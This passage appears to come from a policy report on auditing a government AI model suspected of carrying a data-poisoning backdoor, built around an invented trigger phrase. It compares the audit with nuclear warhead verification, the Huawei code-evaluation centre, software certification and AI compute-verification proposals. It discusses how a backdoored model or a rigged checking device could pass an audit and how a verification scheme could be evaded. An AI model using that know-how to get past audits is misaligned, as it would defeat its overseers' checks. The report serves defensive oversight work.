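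Meanwhile, the White House was taking closer control of the testing centre, now called CAISSI. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had still not resumed publishing five months after the pause began. Its budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

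Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be true. An audit office with the president's attention can get a flaw repaired quickly, but outsiders have less reason to believe it when it reports finding no flaws.

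### What insiders can do about a buried finding

If the ministry suppresses the report on the dredging phrase, the auditor may not take it to a newspaper but can complain in other, lawful ways. An inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct inside an agency, is usually the first choice because the office has cleared staff and can demand documents. Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can bring an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send the complaint to the intelligence committees in Congress.

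The system depends on officials who can obstruct it. In 2019, on the advice of Justice Department lawyers, the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the committees received it about three weeks late. The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

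Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance, although their staff need one. A committee can question the auditor in private and threaten the programme's budget, but it cannot easily explain the problem to voters. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public learned what it was two years later, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. A committee also has to know that an audit exists before it can ask for the results, and it may have nobody who can judge whether 52 out of 61 is a good result for a patching experiment.

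Courts offer a slower check. A judge in a freedom-of-information case can read the disputed documents in private but usually defers to the government on national security. Delay can make even a successful request useless. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and a simple request to the Education Department took 171 days on average.

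The courts' deference has a troubling history. After a military aircraft crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The government replied that the flight had been testing secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the government's claim without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005, partly because the report could still have revealed something about how the aircraft worked.

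A ministry could defend withholding an audit in much the same way. The rule against classifying information to hide an error would seldom stop the ministry, because an error in a secret system is usually also a security weakness. The order prohibits retaliation against an auditor who challenges the classification, and the agency should answer within 60 days. But a challenge to the whole report is unlikely to succeed, because revealing the trigger phrase would be dangerous. The auditor would do better to challenge individual paragraphs, such as the one with the number of tests the model failed.

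All these checks work better if the auditor does not have to confront the ministry. The audit contract could require the auditor to send the full report to the inspector general and the relevant committee on the same day it goes to the ministry. People outside the ministry would then know about the findings without anyone having to accuse it of hiding them.

### Audit laws and classified information

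New audit laws for AI companies are mainly about commercial secrets. In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, under a law known as SB 315. The audits will be annual and begin in 2028 at the earliest, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duties to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, so a developer could pass without anyone having inspected its model's activations.

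The law gives the auditor more access than the public gets. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that the auditor must see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may restrict note-taking, copying and removing documents, much as in a secure reading room. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

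The developer must publish a copy of the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Illinois's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so an investigator with the legal power to demand it could later check whether the redactions were justified.

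A developer can redact a paragraph on national security grounds because it thinks publication would be dangerous, even if no federal official has classified it. A state cannot grant a federal clearance, and a state law cannot authorise a company to show classified material to an uncleared auditor. If the developer has a team working on the ministry's model, the Illinois auditor might therefore be unable to check whether that team follows the company's published safety framework. Buying and adapting a model does not by itself make the ministry a frontier developer under the law.

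Readers of the published report could easily assume that the auditor had examined everything. Financial auditors qualify their opinion when a client withholds important records. An AI auditor could likewise state that classified work was outside the audit, roughly how much of the company's safety programme this affected, and whether a cleared auditor had examined it separately. If even the existence of a contract is secret, every developer's report could carry a standard sentence saying that the opinion covers only unclassified work, so that including it would not reveal the contract.

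## What arms control verification offers

Nuclear inspectors have worked since the 1990s on a problem that resembles the ministry's. They want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, for example before a state dismantles the warhead under a treaty, but the state cannot let them see how the warhead works, partly for legal reasons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids states with nuclear weapons from helping other states build them, so an American official could not lawfully show a warhead design to a Norwegian inspector even if both governments agreed.

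Most past treaties limited missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than warheads. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) explains that negotiators did this partly because they had no way to check warheads without exposing their design. But a treaty that limited the total number of warheads would require inspections of individual ones, as *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) points out. Researchers have built several devices for such inspections.

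### Two demands on one device

An inspection device has to satisfy two parties who suspect each other. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, give each party's demand a name:

- Certification is the host's task. The country that owns the warhead has to assure itself that the device will not reveal any secrets.
- Authentication is the inspector's task. The inspecting party has to assure itself that the device works as designed and that its readings are genuine.

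These demands conflict. A host will not let inspectors bring in their own machine, which could contain a hidden recorder, or take home a machine that might still hold measurements. The host therefore usually keeps the machine before the inspection and has time to tamper with it. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a professor explains that a country that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine show a green light whenever it wants. *Vintage Verification* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017) quotes a Russian weapons expert who watched a demonstration at an American laboratory in the early 2000s: "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it."

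The ministry would face the same demands if an ally asked for proof that the model drafting the ministry's intelligence assessments was sound. As host, the ministry would want to know that the test leaked no reports, while the ally would want to know that it was genuine.

### Attribute checks and the Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, began the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries had more weapons plutonium and uranium than they needed. They wanted to place the surplus under permanent IAEA monitoring without first spending decades converting it into forms that revealed nothing about warheads.

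Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, recounts that the parties considered every available method of measurement. Each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore agreed on an attribute check, in which a device measures the item, compares the results with unclassified thresholds and shows only whether the item passes. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions for plutonium:

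1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is it weapons-grade plutonium?
3. Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

The device answered the first two questions from the energies of the item's gamma rays, and the third from its neutrons. An information barrier kept the measurements from the inspectors. In the prototype, the barrier was a large closed box that showed a green light for yes and a red light for no, and shut down if anyone opened it. The IAEA would also have had plutonium samples that passed all the tests and others that failed them all, so it could have detected a device that always showed green.

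The parties reached a ninth draft of a model agreement, under which a country could not simply take back material it had submitted. They also agreed to design, build and test the equipment jointly, but did not settle how the IAEA would authenticate it. Each device had to come from the country where inspectors would use it, and that country would check it for espionage by methods it did not disclose. Mayhew adds that if the IAEA supplied the equipment instead, a host that rejected it might not explain why or return it. The parties also had not agreed on a budget or a definition of when material was permanently unusable for weapons.

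In 2002 new governments in Washington and Moscow ended the project, deciding to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea later put it. Talks on putting the agreement into practice never took place, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna. American and Russian scientists kept working on the device, and by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. This met the host's demand at least once, but the IAEA would still have needed its own way to authenticate the device.

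Glaser and his co-authors emphasise another weakness of attribute checks. Once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows exactly which forms of cheating will pass. If a warhead contains four kilograms of plutonium and the threshold is two, the host could submit an object containing 2.1 kilograms, keep the rest and get three green lights.

### Template checks and the first genuine warhead

A template check compares the item with a reference warhead of the same type. The device records a radiation fingerprint of each and reports whether they match, so it can detect missing plutonium even when plenty remains. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system, TRIS, whose fingerprints consist of only 16 numbers. Staff at Pantex, the US plant that dismantles warheads, have used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm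 the identity of plutonium parts in containers.

The match is useful only if the reference warhead is genuine. Engel and Danagoulian describe a proposed solution in which inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a warhead at random. A country that relies on its missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to arm them with fakes. Both sides then escort the warhead to the test site under seal.

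Britain and Norway ran into this difficulty in a joint project that began in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an exercise in which Norwegians played "Torland", a country dismantling an "Odin" bomb, and Britons played inspectors from "Luvania". The bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The two countries had designed an information barrier from ordinary electronic parts, which inspectors could remove and examine. It gave the correct answer all four times they used it.

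Other parts of the exercise went less smoothly. The inspectors sealed doors and containers with glue containing glitter, whose random pattern is hard to copy, but some seals peeled off the painted walls. At times there were too few hosts to watch everyone, so inspectors could take measurements unsupervised. The teams only pretended to authenticate the equipment. Both sides finished highly confident that they had followed one object through the whole process. However, no measurement could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb at the start, a limitation they called the initialization problem.

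The British hosted a second exercise in 2010 at one of their own weapons sites, with orders to put security first. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the Norwegian inspectors received no building plans and no description of how the containers were made. They left unable to judge whether the hosts could fool the detector. An auditor who is allowed to test the ministry's model but not to see the software around it would be in a similar position.

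In 2012 the project team tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and it could soon check whether the proportion of one isotope exceeded a threshold. The team also wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which version was easier to check. As of 2015, the team still considered the barrier a research tool.

The two governments also came to distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. A friendly host can make inspectors mistake one for the other. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that a British-American exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily events could disrupt confidence.

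### Electronics simple enough to check

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of research had not produced a widely accepted information barrier. Engineers could build the devices but found it hard to prove that they contained no hidden switches. Kütt and Glaser therefore built one around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. Its parts are large enough to examine under a microscope, and its designers could not have expected it to be used in warhead inspections.

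An AI audit cannot rely on a chip as simple as the 6502, which has about 3,500 transistors. AI models need chips like the H100, which has 80 billion, so anyone who runs an audit inside a hardware enclave has to trust electronics far more complicated than those that nuclear inspectors have failed to agree on.

### A measurement that never records the secret

An information barrier hides a secret after the device has measured it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to avoid measuring the secret at all. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

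The inspectors send neutrons through the warhead towards a bank of detectors. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the raw counts would form an image of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector with some counts beforehand. Suppose that a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way and that a true warhead lets 800 through. The host preloads the detector with 200, and after the measurement it reads

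200 + 800 = 1,000

The host preloads 700 on the detector behind a thicker part of the warhead, where only 300 neutrons get through, so that detector also reads 1,000. The inspector never learns the preloads and sees the same number on every detector. If the item is a fake that lets only 700 neutrons reach the first detector, that detector reads 900.

A dishonest host could preload 300 into the detectors meant for the fake. To catch this, the inspector also measures a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The host must supply a set of preloaded detectors for each item, and the inspector randomly assigns the sets to the items.

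| Item | Reading with the honest preload of 200 | Reading with the dishonest preload of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| True warhead, adds 800 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Fake, adds 700 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the host prepares one set of each kind, the inspector has an even chance of pairing them as the host hopes. Otherwise the readings are 900 and 1,100, and the inspector catches the host. The host's chance of getting through five rounds is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The inspector therefore has about a 97% chance of catching the host, close to the 95% confidence that Glaser (2015) gives in a presentation of the method.

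Real counts also vary by chance, and the variation itself could reveal the secret. Neutron counts follow the Poisson distribution, in which the variance, a measure of spread, equals the average. If the host put exactly 200 counts in the detector every time, only the 800 from the warhead would vary. The total would then average 1,000 with a variance of 800, and after enough repetitions the inspector could work out the secret number from the spread. The host therefore creates the preload with neutrons as well, so that it varies around 200. Two independent Poisson counts add up to another Poisson count:

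Poisson(200) + Poisson(800) = Poisson(1,000)

The inspector could get exactly this distribution by exposing an empty detector at home, so the readings contain no information about the warhead. This protects only an honest host, because a reading of 900 reveals something about the item. That gives the host another reason not to cheat.

Chance variation also limits what the test can detect. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32, so a reading of 900 stands out but one of 990 does not. Longer measurements can reveal smaller deficits. A count of 100,000 typically varies by about 316, so a 1% deficit stands out as clearly as a 10% deficit does in a count of 1,000.

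### What the experiments showed

The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on stacks of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a metal hood. The seven detectors had no electronics. Each contained tiny droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, and the researchers counted the bubbles in photographs.

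With no object in the way, the expected total was 1,191 bubbles per detector. When the hidden stack matched the reference, the readings varied randomly around that number. The researchers then tried four fakes and easily detected the three in which they had swapped the cubes from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one. The fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, matched the reference more closely. A genuine stack would produce a result that unusual about once in 77 tests, so Philippe and colleagues recommended repeating the test or using a stricter criterion.

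They also calculated how often cheating might succeed in a larger inspection. If there were ten items, including the reference, and each mismatch had a 10% chance of escaping notice, the best strategy would succeed 19% of the time in one round. A government might find that too risky, and further rounds would reduce the chance of success. But the experiment used only one beam energy and one viewing angle, and no nuclear material.

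Engel and Danagoulian point out that this method can also miss a change of isotopes, such as the replacement of weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium, which is easier to obtain. In their experiment, a host placed a filter of secret composition in the beam, and the inspector compared the true item with the test item through the same filter. The experiment used metals in place of plutonium isotopes, and measurements of about five minutes detected objects with the wrong mixture. For a real weapon, the host would first have to remove the plutonium core from the explosives. States are still working out how to negotiate such inspections, and VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a workshop with a tabletop exercise on verifying warheads.

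### Managed access

Chemical weapons inspectors have to deal with secrets spread over a whole site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. The host cannot refuse, but it can negotiate managed access, which means limits on what the inspectors see and do inside. For example, it may:

- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
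- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
- let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings instead of entering all of them.

A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it is complying. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so these rules remain untested against a host trying to hide a violation. The exercises in Norway suggest that a cloth covering a secret tool could also hide a container of stolen plutonium, and the inspectors found no good solution to this problem.

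The ministry could apply the rule about buildings to its intelligence reports by fixing the list of training reports in advance and then letting the auditor choose some to read. Suppose 212 of 100,000 reports contain the phrase "seasonal dredging at Karsa" from the invented finding. An auditor who reads 1,000 at random has an 88% chance of seeing the phrase at least once, but would probably see it only two or three times and could easily mistake it for ordinary news about a harbour. Random access works much better when the inspector would recognise a violation on sight, as with a banned chemical.

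### How well the methods fit an AI model

Each arms control method has a rough equivalent in an AI audit.

| Arms control | Closest equivalent in an AI audit | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute check | An agreed pass mark, such as a probe's result | No known set of results identifies a safe model |
| Template check | Comparing the fingerprints of two files | The reference model may have the same flaw |
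| Information barrier | An enclave, or an AI auditor in a box | The chips are too complex for both sides to inspect |
| Preloaded detectors | A cryptographic proof about a model | Someone has to state exactly what "safe" means |
| Seals and escorts | Fingerprints and access logs | People can copy weights without breaking a seal |
| Managed access | A secure room with agreed rules | One hidden report may contain the whole flaw |

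The most serious mismatch between warhead inspections and model audits is that disloyal models have no agreed signature. A warhead must contain certain materials, so inspectors know what to measure, but no one has found a feature that every disloyal model must have. The Trilateral Initiative also checked that something was present, whereas the ministry's auditor has to show that a backdoor is absent. A saboteur who knows the agreed pass mark can train the model to meet it, a weakness it shares with a plutonium threshold.

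Copying matters most when the ministry promises to get rid of something. A country that dismantles a warhead has one fewer and needs scarce material to build another, but a ministry that deletes a compromised model in front of inspectors may still have a copy on a disk. Copies do make comparison easier, because two copies of a file have the same fingerprint, while two warheads of the same type differ slightly. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, though, so if the ministry retrains its model overnight, inspectors cannot tell from the new fingerprint whether it changed the model a little or replaced it.

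Inspectors must also know that the audited model is the one in use. Following the precedent of unannounced visits to missile bases, an inspector could arrive at the analysts' office on a random day and check the fingerprint of the model on their server. But the visit would establish less than it does for warheads. A warhead on a missile is probably genuine because the host depends on it, whereas the ministry may unknowingly depend on a compromised model.

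The Trilateral Initiative's practice of testing with samples that should fail carries over better. The ally could run the ministry's testing device on several models, some with planted backdoors, without revealing which ones. This would not catch a device that recognises the ministry's own model and always approves it. Such cheating is easier here than with a warhead in a sealed container, because the device has to read the model's weights.

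### Verifying an AI treaty

A treaty between rival governments would be harder to verify than a single audit for an ally. Because weights are easy to copy, most proposals would monitor chips instead, which, like plutonium, are expensive, hard to make and needed in large quantities. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with the training the owner had declared. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty that would gather advanced chips in monitored data centres and limit the size of training runs.

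A working draft from MIRI in 2026 is more detailed about the equipment. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that measuring the total amount of computing reveals too little about what the chips did. Governments might agree, for example, to run only approved models or to forbid certain uses. The design therefore keeps evidence of each computation, in five steps:

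1. Small devices called network taps copy the data passing in and out of a group of AI chips. They compute a fingerprint of each portion and send only the fingerprints to the verifying country.
2. The data centre's owner keeps the original data and a list of what each portion contained.
3. The verifier later chooses some fingerprints at random. The owner has to bring the matching data to an isolated room in the same data centre.
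4. Three sets of computers in that room repeat the computation and check it against the rules. The owner trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last.
5. A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree. If nothing is wrong, it might consist only of the fingerprints that the verifier had chosen.

Neither country has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya considers a mutually trusted chip nearly impossible, partly because of experience with nuclear arms control and partly because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding or moving any component. Both countries need to inspect only simple equipment, such as enclosures, one-way links and fused glass fibre splitters that send the same light to both sides.

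Random checks keep the cost down. If a fraction p of the computations breaks the rules, and a check always recognises a violation, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of detecting violations that make up 0.1% of computations, whether the data centre ran a million or a billion. That may be enough to deter a government that wants to cheat undetected.

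Cankaya invites criticism of the draft and lists many unsolved problems. A mismatched fingerprint could mean cheating or a random hardware error, and the two countries would need a procedure to decide which. A computer in the isolated room could also be rigged to leak data one bit at a time through deliberate wrong answers, so the countries would have to limit the number of faults they tolerated. Engineers have not yet built the whole system and tested it against attacks. The system also covers only data centres that the verifier knows about, so a government could run copies of any model in a secret one.

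The design is an incomplete way to inspect a model's internals. Any program that the parties accept can run in the isolated room, which could include probes, and the evidence can include compressed activations. But somebody still has to decide whether a model deserves approval, and Cankaya lists backdoor detection as an open question.

The design is much better at showing which model is in use. Given the approved weights, the software versions and the number of requests the chips were handling together, the computers in the room should reproduce an answer exactly, including rounding errors. The ministry could put a tap on its analysts' server and let an inspector choose 300 summaries at random. If the audited model reproduced all 300, the inspector could be 95% confident that that model had written at least 99% of the summaries. But if the ministry had used a different model for one summary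 in 10,000, the inspector would miss it 97% of the time. An inspector who suspected this would do better to choose more summaries on sensitive subjects, such as arms shipments.

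## What software assurance for secret and proprietary code offers

Few devices for checking warheads have left the laboratory, but governments have routinely inspected secret and proprietary software since the 1980s. Software inspection is closer to the ministry's problem than warhead inspection is, because software evaluators also look for flaws in something that anyone can copy and its owner can change overnight. The ministry can learn as much from their failures as from their methods.

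### Britain's Huawei centre

British phone companies had bought a lot of equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and the government wanted to know what risks its software contained. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it. According to Verdict, the minister Oliver Dowden explained that Huawei's legal ownership was meant to protect its intellectual property, while GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, vetted the staff.

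The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reports that the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. All of them needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months to get, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. One recruit failed the vetting and had to leave. Both sides also had to accept the building, so government security teams checked that it was secure enough and Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all of the company's source code.

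The oversight board, set up in 2014, divided control between the parties. The head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other officials and the phone companies had seats. Every year, cleared staff from the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, hiring or plans, but they did not judge the quality of the technical work. The auditors' complaints were mostly minor, such as late deliveries from Huawei.

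The technical findings were much worse. In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, an encryption library, in four different versions, so an engineer fixing one copy could easily miss the others. A later release had only six copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. The centre also found code that made a function with a safe name run an unsafe one, which could mislead anyone reading it. A flaw found in 2019 was "of national significance", according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*, though Huawei fixed it before anyone exploited it.

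The board published such details every year while the source code stayed secret. Its reports gave the number and type of defects but not their exact location. All the members, including Huawei's representatives, agreed on the 2019 report and decided that it needed no confidential annex. These reports are a useful precedent for publishing the ministry's failure rates without the trigger phrase.

Publication did not make Huawei act quickly. British officials had first demanded better control of software versions in 2010. In 2016 the centre described many of the underlying problems, and Huawei rejected its findings. That year the HCSEC Oversight Board still considered the risks to national security sufficiently mitigated. From 2018 the board gave only "limited assurance", and Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements.

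The National Cyber Security Centre blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Huawei (2019) then announced that the board's report had confirmed there were no backdoors in its technology. The board had not concluded this, and the evaluation centre could not have established it, because it could not show that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks.

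### Matching the inspected code to the running code

Programmers write source code, which other people can read. A program called a compiler, together with other tools, turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs:

binary = build(source, tools, settings)

If the staff in Banbury built the source code themselves and got the same file that the phone companies had installed, they would know they had read the right code. Harmless differences, such as the build date, were allowed if somebody could explain each one. The board called such a match binary equivalence.

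Huawei supplied four products for a trial. It produced a repeatable build of one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British company could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their software. The centre had not finished checking the other three by the end of 2018. The HCSEC Oversight Board traced the difficulty to Huawei's working methods, so a failed match did not necessarily mean that anyone was hiding something. Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same source, and components with the same version number differed from each other.

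According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, by the end of 2020 Huawei had provided eight product builds that the centre could link to their source code, and it promised to do the same for every product it sold to British phone companies. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of the software. Code can match the product and still be bad, because a match shows only that the evaluators read the right code.

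Matching binaries can also share a backdoor that the build tools inserted. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor whenever it builds the program that checks passwords. When it builds a new compiler, it inserts the same malicious code there too. The source code of both programs can be clean, and two people who use the same compromised compiler will get identical binaries. An evaluator can detect this by rebuilding the compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results.

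### What became of the centre

American sanctions on Huawei, which began in May 2019, also covered the centre because it was part of the company, and they made the centre's work harder. In November 2020 Huawei moved it to a new subsidiary that was not on the sanctions list. An auditor that is legally part of a developer could run into the same problem if a government restricted that developer.

The sanctions also cut Huawei off from chips made with certain American technology. The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*, an October 2022 order, gives this as one reason for removing Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027, since chips made with unknown tools might be impossible to check. It also cites the board's findings on poor engineering and argues that the Chinese state could compel Huawei's employees to act without the company's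 knowledge. Inspecting existing code could not rule this out, because an employee might add a backdoor to the next update.

The government kept the centre as the usual evaluator of the remaining equipment. But phone companies objected that waiting for its tests could delay urgent repairs, according to the UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022). The final order lets them install an emergency patch first, provided they limit the risk and the government agrees to its continued use after an evaluation. The ministry will need a similar rule, since it may have to replace a faulty model before an auditor has had weeks to examine the new one.

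The public reports stopped after 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relays a Telegraph report that the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, had decided to shelve the next one. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government later said the board's work had ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it. The company that holds the centre was still filing documents in December 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, but the centre's findings are no longer public.

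British policy has since moved further towards secrecy. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes proposals from August 2026 to extend powers like those used against Huawei to energy, health and other sectors. Ministers could block a supplier without naming it publicly. If the ministry wants people to keep believing its audits, the duty to publish should not depend on who is minister. A contract or law could fix the date and minimum content of each public report.

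### Grades and what they certify

The Huawei centre examined one company's products for one country. Most software evaluation instead produces a grade that many buyers can use. The first widely used system was the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which the NSA's computer security centre published in 1983. The United States, Canada and several European countries jointly developed its replacement, the Common Criteria, in the 1990s.

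| | Orange Book | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Evaluators working for the NSA | Commercial laboratories that a national authority supervises |
| Who pays for the tests | Mostly the US government | Usually the developer |
| What the product must satisfy | A fixed list of requirements for each class | A written claim about that product |
| Grades | D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1, the highest | EAL1 to EAL7, the highest |
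| What a higher grade adds | More security functions and stricter checks | Stricter checks of the same claim |

The written claim in the Common Criteria is called a security target. It lists the threats the product should resist, the conditions it assumes and the functions that provide protection. The developer normally writes it, but buyers can publish a standard claim, called a protection profile, for a type of product. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests whether the product works as described. At EAL4 it also examines the design and a sample of the source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply a mathematical treatment of the design.

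A high grade can therefore support a modest claim. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, but the certified claim assumed that users were not hostile and that attacks would be accidental or casual. The certificate did not rule out an attack like the Blaster worm, which spread around the world in August 2003 through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor. Grades also apply only to one version and set-up. Windows NT 3.5 earned the Orange Book's C2 grade in 1995 on a computer with no network connection, a set-up few customers would have wanted.

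The developer pays for the tests and can choose the laboratory, which gives it some influence. National authorities try to limit this influence by checking the laboratories and reviewing their reports. In Britain, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) lists the standards that one company, NCC Group, may test products against, including the foundation grade of a separate British scheme.

Outsiders find it harder to judge an evaluation when the report is secret. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University showed they could tap two common card-payment terminals with simple tools and record customers' PINs. The banks' trade association had said such terminals had been evaluated under the Common Criteria, but GCHQ had not certified them, and the researchers could not get the reports. The ministry should expect outsiders to be just as suspicious if it announces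 that its model has "passed an audit" without saying what the auditor tested.

Governments recognise one another's certificates under the Common Criteria arrangement, which began in 1998 and has more than 30 member countries. Members at first accepted certificates up to EAL4, but since 2014 they have accepted them only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation used a protection profile that the countries had developed together. The change reflected a concern that laboratories applied the higher grades differently. A country can also refuse a certificate if the product will protect classified information. An ally might therefore accept the ministry's certificate for an office program and still demand its own audit of the intelligence model.

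### Approving equipment that protects secrets

The United States relies on the NSA itself to evaluate equipment that encrypts classified information. Under the traditional procedure, the agency's engineers work with a cleared manufacturer from the design stage, and the cipher may be secret. Government users learn that a device is approved, but there is no public report of its test results.

A newer programme, Commercial Solutions for Classified, accepts commercial products if the user encrypts the data twice, so that an attacker who breaks one layer still has to break the other. Each product has to meet the relevant requirements, and the two layers have to be sufficiently independent, for example by coming from different manufacturers. The ministry could use the same principle by having a second model from a different developer summarise a sample of the same reports. The second model might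 include an arms shipment that the first left out, although two models trained on the same poisoned reports could share a flaw.

Before the Council of the European Union approves encryption equipment for classified EU information, one member state evaluates the product. A qualified authority from another state, which took no part in designing or making it, normally carries out a second evaluation, so neither state has to rely on the other's findings. The ministry and its ally could use the same arrangement if the ally's specialists had clearance to enter the ministry's secure room.

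Such checks matter because the agencies that know most about encryption also break it. American officials can reasonably expect the NSA to protect American secrets, but other people who rely on its advice cannot be as sure that it will protect theirs.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for most of the US government, published a standard for generating random numbers. Encryption depends on these numbers, since anyone who can predict them can often work out the keys. One of the four generators in the standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

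It uses two public points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it calculates an output r and the next secret number s′:

r = x(sQ)

s′ = x(sP)

Here x means the horizontal coordinate of a point. Suppose that whoever chose P and Q knew a number d such that P = dQ. That person could take the point sQ behind an output and multiply it by d:

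d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next secret number, so the person could predict every later output. The generator usually leaves out 16 bits of each output, but the person only has to try the 65,536 possibilities and check which one fits the next output.

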